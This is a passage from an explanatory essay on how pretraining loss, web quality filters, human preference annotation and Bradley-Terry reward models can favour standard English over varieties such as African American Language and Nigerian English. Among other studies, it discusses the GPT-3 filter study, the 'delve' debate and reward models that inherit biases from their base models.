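If a word has an overall frequency of 0.0001 and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 in context, it adds ln 100, or 4.61, to the sum. A word with an overall frequency of 0.05 and a probability of 0.20 in context adds only ln 4, or 1.39. The rare word adds more because the context makes it 100 times as likely, compared with 4 times for the common word.

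Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) add a third confound, meaning, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In their account, a writer has a message and makes an error in wording it with a small probability ε. The log probability of a grammatical sentence is then roughly ln P(message), and that of a version with one error is roughly ln P(message) + ln ε, plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels the message and leaves a quantity that depends on the error, which is the argument for testing models on minimal pairs. When two sentences have different messages, that difference can outweigh the error. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", as one would expect given that Earth has only one moon.

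Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Differences in probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable speakers found the two sentences. But when the researchers pooled the English sentences, the scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. On every measure they tried, including SLOR, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

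Evelina Leivada and colleagues regard the need to compare sentences in pairs as a real difference between models and people, who can recognise a bad sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts the overlap between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the overlap doesn't show that a model has failed to learn grammar. This is a convincing defence of the models, but the critics' point matters more to a developer building a score, who can't set a minimum probability and reject everything below it as ungrammatical.

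Minimal pairs can also mislead testers when language varieties differ. The identity theft sentence means the same thing with or without "is", and each version is grammatical in its own variety. A model trained mostly on mainstream English will probably give the version with "is" a higher probability, and a tester who mistook the AAL version for an error would count that as a success. A strict reading of Hu and colleagues' account avoids this mistake because it treats the choice between two grammatical wordings as part of the message. The difference in probability would then reflect only which wording was more common in the training text.

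### How a quality filter works

Developers do not train on everything they can download. Much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech, so they filter Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. They usually identify the language of each page, apply some simple rules and remove duplicates. Many then score the remaining pages for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual procedure with a classifier:

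1. Choose a small reference set that is supposed to be high quality, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the reference set from ordinary web pages.
3. Give every web page the classifier's score.
4. Keep the highest-scoring fraction, for example the top 10%.

The score measures how closely a document resembles the reference set, which is not obviously the same as quality. The same paper finds that the procedure also gives more weight to the reference documents least like the ordinary web.

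Some developers use perplexity instead. They fit a small language model to text in a given language, measure its perplexity on each web page and apply a threshold. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this keeps text that resembles whatever the small model was fitted to. Predictability then matters both in selecting pages and in the pretraining loss.

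### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter kept

In the best-known study of these filters, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. Their reference set combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that had been popular on Reddit. They then used the filter to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

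The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, these factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. First- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

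These scores did not match other judgements of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored similarly. For essays from an English proficiency test, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that any choice of reference text reflects a belief about whose language is valuable, and that no collection of text is truly general-purpose.

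Later papers sometimes cite this study for claims it did not test. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites it as showing that filters disproportionately reject non-standard varieties, but the study compared places and schools and did not measure dialect.

### Filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dialect by running 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that a dialect classifier had identified as African American Language (AAL) or White Mainstream English. Some of the filters used a language model to rate the text. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL pages. Two of the other three had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set alone does not explain the result. The mainstream pages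 were also about 50% longer on average, which could explain part of the gap for any filter that scores longer text higher.

The collections contain very little AAL. The classifier identified it in about 0.18% of documents in a sample of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, in 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb, and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that its developers selected for educational value. These figures fit the claim that stricter filtering removes more AAL, but they are rough. Deas and colleagues asked three AAL speakers to check some of the documents, and the speakers found features of AAL in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

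The AAL text that passes the filters can also misrepresent the variety. The same three speakers examined texts from C4, a filtered web collection that excludes pages containing words on a block list. They judged that 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated AAL. Hip hop lyrics were also common, and nothing in the training text marks them as lyrics. Most of the 16 filters would keep transcripts of ordinary AAL conversation more readily than lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are available online. Loosening the filters would therefore only partly solve the problem.

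Filtering and low temperature compound each other, so two mild biases toward a common form can nearly eliminate a rarer one. Suppose again that the rarer form makes up 5% of uses on the web, and that a filter keeps 10% of the pages with the common form but only 2% of those with the rarer one (these retention rates are invented). The rarer form's share of the training text falls to about 1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the system will then use it about once in 9,000 opportunities, compared with once in 20 on the web.

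### Language models as raters

Many current filters rely on a language model's ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026) summarises one example, the filter used for FineWeb-Edu. Meta's Llama 3 rated 450,000 web documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. Developers then trained a smaller model on those ratings, used it to score the whole collection and kept documents that scored at least 3. This removed about 92% of the text.

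A language model asked to rate educational value could still score text highly for its formal, encyclopaedic style rather than its content, even though the request seems more neutral than a comparison with Wikipedia. This makes trends in the scores hard to interpret. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the share of FineWeb text scoring at least 3 grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Web pages may have become more educational, or they may only have moved closer to a style that the rater scores highly.

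Other filters assess correct language directly. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, used a collection whose filter rates "language correctness" along with accuracy, clarity and depth. These criteria, as the paper lists them, do not name a language variety, so the result depends on the standard the rater learned. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) avoided general ratings of this kind. In preliminary tests, a language model's ratings became inconsistent when the question was about overall quality, which the paper calls "inherently ambiguous". It used separate questions about educational value, science content and toxicity instead.

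### Smaller languages

Filters for smaller languages often have to rely on standards of quality taken from English. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English filters. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language. Models trained on these documents did about as well on standard tests as models trained on text selected by the best existing multilingual filter.

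The researchers also looked for cultural bias. On a test of cultural knowledge, their largest model answered 61.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the multilingual filter and 59.3% for a version of their filter trained only on English text. They conclude that the adaptation adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English filter and the underlying text representations have none. The main question, whether either of those is biased, remains open. The test also measured only knowledge of facts, such as facts about Brazil, and not whether the filter keeps Brazilian usage. Translation could hide dialect forms from the English filter, which might protect them, or it could produce clumsy English that scores badly.

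Even a working filter can treat languages unequally. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, and found a different mixture of commercial and informative text in each, so a single threshold may remove too much in some languages and too little in others. Filters also fail outright. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three classifiers trained to find good Arabic text, two of which identified none of the high-quality examples in a test. Both still had high accuracy on ordinary web text, probably because most of that text is poor and a filter that rejects everything is therefore usually right.

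Developers could catch some of these failures by reading what a filter rejects. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) inspected the 25 highest- and lowest-ranked samples for each classifier and checked that the low ones were poorly written or uninformative. This check is useful for spam, but readers would have to know the dialects concerned to notice that a filter was removing them. Otherwise, they might well approve the same rejections as the filter.

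### Language as a data set

In 2024 Erdocia, Migge and Schneider objected to the treatment of language as a data set. The filtering evidence gives their objection some support. A developer has to turn usage into text to count it, and this easily loses information about who was speaking, to whom and why. For example, an advertisement that imitates AAL and a message between two AAL speakers can add the same words to the count. The count also leaves out any conversation that nobody wrote down.

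A defender of the loss could reply that a frequency measure is more descriptive than any language academy, because it gives weight to forms that no dictionary lists and excludes none. A base model can learn "next tomorrow" without an academy's approval. The Real Academia Española fears that models will over-represent some regions' Spanish, but a developer could in principle correct the proportions by changing the mixture of training text.

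This is a fair defence of the loss taken alone, but the loss describes the filtered collection, which can differ greatly from how people speak and write. Besides counting forms, linguists who describe a variety ask speakers which sentences they accept and record where and when people use each form. This evidence lets them distinguish "different to" from "should of" when the two are equally rare, which they couldn't do from probabilities alone.

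The description also becomes more like a prescription when a system writes at a low temperature or a developer uses the model to judge other text. Reward models are an example of the second use. Developers usually build them from pretrained language models, so they can inherit these leanings before any annotator has made a choice.

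## Collecting human comparisons of language

A base model tends towards common wording because of its training text. Annotators who compare its answers judge that wording directly, and they may apply standards that nobody has written down. Developers collect these comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

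A fairly small contract with a data company to collect human comparisons costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Developers keep most of this work private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders know the general procedure, but they usually have to infer how a particular developer handled questions of language.

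### From the prompt to the recorded choice

Collection starts with prompts, either written by the annotators, as in Anthropic's early interface, or supplied by the developer. If all the prompts are in formal standard English, annotators never have to decide how an assistant should answer a message in Nigerian English.

The model in training, or a closely related one, then writes the candidate answers. Developers prefer these answers because unrelated models write differently, but using them limits what annotators can reward. Suppose the courier company's assistant writes "next tomorrow" in 1% of its replies. If it drafts two replies independently, only about 2% of pairs will contain one reply with the phrase and one without. Annotators can't express a preference about the phrase in the other 98%.

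The developer and the data company also agree on written guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents with many corner cases. Instructions to reward "fluent" English or "prefer the clearer answer" leave the annotator to decide which variety of English to favour. Ugwuanyi says that developers typically tell annotators to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency, and that this promotes standard English. That is plausible, but most guidelines are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how common such instructions are or whether the guidelines mention dialect.

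Recruiters may apply their own language standard before any comparisons are collected. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed people across the annotation industry. A manager in Kenya told them that firms ask for a degree partly as a quick test of whether applicants can read and write English. Arends and Cleary found job titles such as "Freelance English Proofreader – AI Tutor" among the listings of Mindrift, which asks applicants to state their language proficiency. Proofreaders correct departures from a codified standard for a living, so they probably notice more of them than other readers do. The job titles don't show whether these recruits compare answers or do some other task.

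Screen layout and the pace of work can also affect which answer annotators choose. Lambert warns of *prefix bias*, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the choice. An unfamiliar phrase in the first line could therefore hurt an answer's chances more than the same phrase further down, especially when annotators are in a hurry. Annotators are often rushed, as Wang and colleagues found that companies commonly raised the daily target as soon as most workers could meet it.

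Annotators usually record their choice on a scale, such as a five-point one that runs from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Developers often reduce these responses to a winner and a loser before they train the reward model. A slight preference for mainstream wording then counts as much as a strong objection to a false statement.

The company also checks the work. In the Indian firms that Wang and colleagues studied, each checker reviewed everything from four or five annotators. A senior checker then sampled the results, and a project manager looked at them last. Accuracy after these checks was usually around 98%. Such checks suit tasks with a right answer, but for wording, "accuracy" may only mean agreement with the checker. Suppose four out of ten annotators accept "next tomorrow" and the company drops two of those four for disagreeing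 with its reference answers. Acceptance falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind, and the data looks better because agreement rises from 60% to 75%.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Guidelines usually name broad qualities, such as helpfulness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well such qualities predict people's ratings, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 crowdworkers living in 35 countries first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. They then held a median of six conversations each. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

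The analysis covered seven qualities and 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants rated helpfulness as most important (an average of 89.6), followed by factual and informative answers (88.7) and answers that are "well-written and coherent" (86.8). Chen and colleagues then compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for each answer's model and position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
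|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, though no survey question mentioned it. People who called a quality important did not reliably give more weight to the matching text feature. The average difference was 0.09 rating points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

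People may still have reported their values accurately. Chen and colleagues also measured each quality by asking how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. On that measure, people who cared more about a quality did reward it more, by an average of 0.93 points. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have wanted information and taken length as a sign of it, or the longer answers may have contained more of it.

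Specific requests were more revealing, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A developer who wants to know whether annotators accept Nigerian usage should therefore ask about actual phrases, because a general question about good writing may reveal very little.

The study doesn't show whose English the participants thought well-written. Its measure of coherence counted cut-off text, invented dialogue and heavy repetition, and no measure covered dialect. The participants were also rating answers in their own conversations, whereas contract annotators have to satisfy guidelines and checkers. Guidelines might well reduce the effect of length, but annotators told to reward "well-written" answers would still have to decide what that means.

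### A preference for typical text

Annotators also tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues reported this in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result as a preference that remains when the two answers are equally correct. The pretraining loss already makes common wording more probable, and this *typicality bias* then leads annotators to choose it more often than its accuracy justifies.

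Collecting more comparisons does not remove annotators' bias toward typical language. If annotators pick the more typical of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a million comparisons will give a very precise estimate of that rate, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce the bias.

The consequences for dialect are less certain. A form that is rare in a base model's training text can be familiar to the annotator. An annotator in Lagos might choose "next tomorrow" because it is familiar, or avoid it because it looks unusual in a company's reply. The summary of Zhang and colleagues' result does not distinguish between these cases.

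Typicality bias is one of several proposed causes of *mode collapse*, in which a model's answers become too alike. A model can also learn repetition from the examples it is trained to imitate, even if no annotator preferred it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Researchers also disagree about which stage of training causes the collapse. The same paper cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a comparison by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most variety during training on examples.

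### Do annotators prefer words like "delve"?

Overused words offer a more direct test of annotators' influence. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words appeared far more often in ChatGPT's output than in the scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia text that Juzek and Ward examined, so ordinary training text is an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data.

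They then gave abstracts by people and by ChatGPT to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and a chat version that had also had fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how predictable the text was to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable. The base model scored 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's, while the chat version scored 1.05 for the human abstracts and 0.89 for ChatGPT's. Something after pretraining had evidently made ChatGPT's style more predictable to the model. The test can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other fine-tuning, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other features of the style.

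Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, an online research platform. They had ChatGPT write two versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Each participant chose between the versions in five such pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version contained the words and a few checks of attention and English. After exclusions, 607 ratings of the test pairs remained.

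Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.174). In half the test pairs, one version had a form of "delve" in its first sentence. In a follow-up analysis, participants rejected that version about eight percentage points more often than expected by chance (p = 0.023). Participants showed no clear preference in the other pairs.

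These results don't support the idea that raters like "delve", but they don't refute it for the annotators who trained ChatGPT-3.5. By 2024 some participants may have associated the word with ChatGPT, a reason to avoid it that those annotators didn't have. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the method of writing the abstracts was also a problem. Adding "surpasses" to a summary of research it doesn't describe makes the summary worse, even for readers who like the word.

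Juzek and Ward used a different method in their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave two versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Meta had trained only the Instruct version on preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's, although the first figure represents only one or two uses. More convincingly, 813 of the 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the base model were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

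The two researchers next had the Instruct version write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and scored each version by the words it contained. A word added its percentage increase between the two models, divided by 1,000:

word score = (1/1000) × 100 × (rate in Instruct − rate in base) / rate in base

"Revolutionize", up 1,160%, added 1.16 to a version's score, while "of", up 2%, added 0.002. The researchers kept versions of similar length and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract. In the 30 pairs used in the experiment, the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7. These pairs were fairer than the earlier ones because nobody had forced any particular word into the text.

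This time they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official language or widely used, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. They excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. If participants had no preference, the probability of a result this uneven would be below 1%, based on a chi-square test.

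That test treats the ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 of them. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, and also estimated a preference of 52.4%. Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant, but their figures compare it with zero instead of 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is too close to rule out chance by the usual standard.

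Even if the 52.4% figure were reliable, the cause of the overuse would remain partly uncertain. Juzek and Ward suggest that preferences too slight to notice become entrenched when developers train on very large numbers of comparisons. They did not train a model on their participants' choices, so they did not test this. High-scoring abstracts might also have differed in sentence structure. The two Llama versions differ in more than preference training, although Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that the other differences cause overuse.

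The follow-up also did not test "delve" itself, because the researchers removed every abstract containing any of the 21 words from 2024. The closest case is "nuanced". Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, but it hints that readers turn against a word once it stands out. Future annotators may do the same and so teach models to avoid words that now look artificial.

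### Did "delve" come from African annotators?

On 16 April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation in *The Guardian* for AI systems' use of "delve". In a passage quoted by Ugwuanyi, he wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in the English of England or the United States. He argued that workers in Nigeria supplied examples in their own English, which produced a system that "writes slightly like an African". Willison (2024) summarised the economic side of the theory, writing that companies like OpenAI often send annotation work to countries such as Nigeria, where people's English is excellent and wages are low.

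Hern's account holds only if African annotators did much of the work that formed ChatGPT's style. Little public information exists about those annotators, so Juzek and Ward had to guess whom to recruit. They cite a 2023 *Time* report about Kenyan workers whom OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic. The report shows that OpenAI used African labour, but not that these workers chose between styles of writing.

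The account also depends on those annotators favouring "delve". Ugwuanyi also checked how often "delve into" appears in news from each country, and found the highest rates in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the countries with the highest rates. Ugwuanyi concludes that corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim, and that commentators have associated the word with Nigerians because of attitudes to their English.

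The check weakens the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be above both. Journalists' prose may also differ from business English and from whatever annotators write or prefer. Juzek and Ward's 2024 paper made a similar check with the International Corpus of English and did not find the 21 words especially common in any variety. But most of the corpus's national collections contain only about a million words. At the rates Ugwuanyi found in news before ChatGPT, a collection that size would contain "delve into" once or twice, far too few to compare countries.

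Even if Nigerians did use "delve" more, they might not have taught it to ChatGPT through comparisons. Hern's passage describes workers writing examples for the model to imitate, rather than choosing between two answers. To trace how ChatGPT picked up the word, OpenAI would have to publish the examples, the choices, the annotators' countries, and how often the model used the word before and after each stage of training.

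The argument was already heated when Hern's article appeared. Nine days earlier, Paul Graham had taken the word "delve" in an email as a sign of ChatGPT, and added that he also disliked the word. One person replied that people who grow up where English is not the spoken language often use "written-first" words because they learned English from writing. Others connected Graham's remark to teachers in Britain and the United States who suspect African students of cheating when their English is good.

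These replies are compatible with the corpus check, because a word can be ordinary in Nigerian formal writing without being more common there than elsewhere. If the word is ordinary there, Graham's test is unfair to Nigerian applicants, whether or not any Nigerian ever worked on ChatGPT.

Besides Graham, Ugwuanyi criticises Hern, who called it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi thinks the phrase implies that African English is legitimate only while it does not resemble a machine's. Hern might instead have meant that it is unfair for workers to be mistaken for the system they helped to build. Either way, calling "delve" African without good evidence gives readers another reason to distrust African writers.

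### Do annotators come to accept the standard?

The philosopher Farhang Erfani's theory of "subjectification", which Ugwuanyi applies to language, suggests how annotators could absorb a system's idea of good language. In this theory, a system gives people a format to work in, so it does not need to force its values on them. Annotators who repeatedly make choices that count as correct only under the system's assumptions would come to share those assumptions and help to enforce them.

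Ugwuanyi also cites Wang and colleagues as evidence that quality control based on Western norms makes annotators suppress their own English. The study's interviews only weakly support this claim. All 25 annotators were in India, and most labelled images and video for the car industry. The participants in Kenya, Nigeria and other countries were managers.

The interviews do document the working conditions that Erfani's theory requires. Clients set the rules, and annotators had little influence over them. One annotator said a client rejected a batch because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline did not require this. The annotator objected that the distinction made no difference where a fence already kept the car away, but his seniors dismissed the point as laziness. A team comparing wordings under similar management would have strong reasons to follow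 the client's idea of good English.

But annotators can follow a rule without believing in it. The annotator in the grass dispute still thought the rule was pointless. Another said that a label "doesn't means it's right" and called the criteria a matter of the client's liking. Some workers took pride in meeting the client's standard exactly, which fits Erfani's account somewhat better, but they were proud of accurate data and were not expressing a view about language.

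Researchers could test the theory by asking new annotators to judge sentences in their own variety, then repeating the questions after several months of work. Someone other than the employer would have to ask the questions, since workers might otherwise give the answers their checkers reward. If annotators began to rate their own variety lower only on the job, they would be applying a client's rule. If they also began to rate it lower in private, and similar people in other work did not, the results would directly support Erfani's claim.

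## Turning comparisons into a reward score

Developers use an equation to fit a reward model to annotators' comparisons, turning many people's votes into one number. The equation determines how disagreements about wording affect that number.

### Scoring text by formula

Before reward models, researchers usually scored machine-written text by comparing it with a version written by a person. BLEU, a measure for machine translation, counts how many of the machine's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a similar measure for summaries, which counts the word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with "ideal" summaries written by people.

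Formulas like these reward resemblance to a reference text, regardless of meaning. Suppose the courier company's reference reply is "It will reach you the day after tomorrow", and a reply's score is the share of those eight words it contains, roughly the simplest form of ROUGE. "It will reach you next tomorrow" contains five of them and scores 63%, while "It will not reach you the day after tomorrow" contains all eight and scores 100%.

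Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations of machine translation and found that they agreed closely, provided the datasets were the same or large enough. Coughlin suggests that evaluators without enough context or expertise fall back on something like counting matching words. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence that BLEU can substitute for human judgement.

Other comparisons found weak agreement between the formulas and human ratings. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which covers a competition between text-generating systems, found correlations below 0.2 between word-overlap measures and people's ratings of quality and naturalness. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) examined human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found that ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well but can hardly identify the individual summaries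 people like. This is a serious weakness in training, which needs a score for each answer.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), a model trained only on ROUGE achieved the highest ROUGE scores, but people found its summaries the least readable of those they compared. The most readable summaries came from a model trained on both ROUGE and the ordinary word-prediction loss.

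*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* learned a score from the human ratings instead. The score needed no reference text, matched people's judgements better than ROUGE did, and led to summaries that people rated higher. Lambert and colleagues credit Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation with a change from choosing among groups of answers to choosing between pairs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a policy against it. People judged the results better than summaries from training on ROUGE, and even better than the human-written references, which a formula like ROUGE treats as the best possible summaries.

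However, critics who dislike the English of a reference text can propose another, and a learned score gives them no text to replace.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an equation for predicting the winner of a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual version:

P(A beats B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B))

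Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x,A) and r(x,B) are their scores. The number e is about 2.718. Each answer has a weight, e raised to the power of its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the total weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's weight leaves only the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,A) − r(x,B))) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

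The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any gap between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1.10 gives it 75%, and a gap of −2.20 gives it 10%.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training looks for the ones that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For N comparisons, the loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected))

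This loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, with the annotator's choice in place of the next word. A comparison adds 0.29 to the sum if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 75% chance, and 1.39 if it gave that answer a 25% chance. When many annotators have judged the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A being chosen equals p, the share of annotators who chose A. The gap between the two scores is then ln(p / (1 − p)).

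The reward model is normally a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the whole network, so the model can also score answers that were not in the comparisons.

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. If a reply to one customer scores 3 and a reply to another scores 1, the first reply therefore isn't necessarily better. No particular score marks the point at which wording becomes acceptable, either.

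Because comparisons don't record annotators' reasons, the loss lowers the score of whatever the rejected answers have in common. If replies with "next tomorrow" also tend to be shorter, a reward model could learn to penalise the phrase, the length or both, and its predictions on similar pairs would look equally good whichever it learned.

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with comparisons they kept out of training. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, puts the best results in practice at 60–75%. Disagreement among annotators limits how high this figure can go. If they split 75 to 25 on every pair, no model could predict more than 75% of their choices. A developer therefore needs to know how often annotators agree with one another to tell whether a low score reflects a bad reward model or their disagreement.

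### One number for two groups

To see how the equation applies to a divided group, suppose 80% of annotators choose the standard form, "the day after tomorrow", in 75% of comparisons. The other 20% choose it in only 10%, and everyone judges the same number of pairs. The pooled rate is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 62%.

| Annotators | Choose the standard form | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
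| Larger group (80%) | 75% | 1.10 |
| Smaller group (20%) | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone together | 62% | 0.49 |

The single score understates the larger group's preference by more than half and has the wrong sign for the smaller group. As with typicality bias, more comparisons from the same people would not correct this.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects an annotator's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's group or how they read the instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. A developer who pools comparisons is therefore using this rule to combine annotators'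 preferences, probably without meaning to.

The rule largely ignores how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, even though the minority who need the grant lose far more than the majority gain.

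The courier example can show the same effect if the size of a score gap measures the strength of a preference. If the smaller group grows to 35% of annotators, the pooled rate for the standard form is 52%, so its score is still slightly higher. But the average of the individual gaps is 0.65 × 1.10 − 0.35 × 2.20, or about −0.05, which slightly favours "next tomorrow". Averaging is not obviously right, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a small group of grammar purists might feel more strongly than anyone.

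Pooling does less harm when disagreement is random. The same paper shows that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Disagreement over dialect is unlikely to meet that condition, since speakers of different varieties may agree about most replies but disagree sharply over a few phrases. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

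Borda count can also reward exaggeration. If the larger group always chose the standard form instead of choosing it 75% of the time, the pooled rate would rise from 62% to 82%. The smaller group could lower the rate by only two points by always rejecting the standard form.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model's scores also reflect preferences that its annotators never expressed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that some biases of the underlying language model survive training on comparisons. The paper studied ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

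One way to compare reward models is to ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In one comparison, the same developer had trained both models on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to versions of "Freedom".

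The new study used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. When the question was about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Smaller Llama and Gemma models showed a similar split in the probabilities they gave to these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

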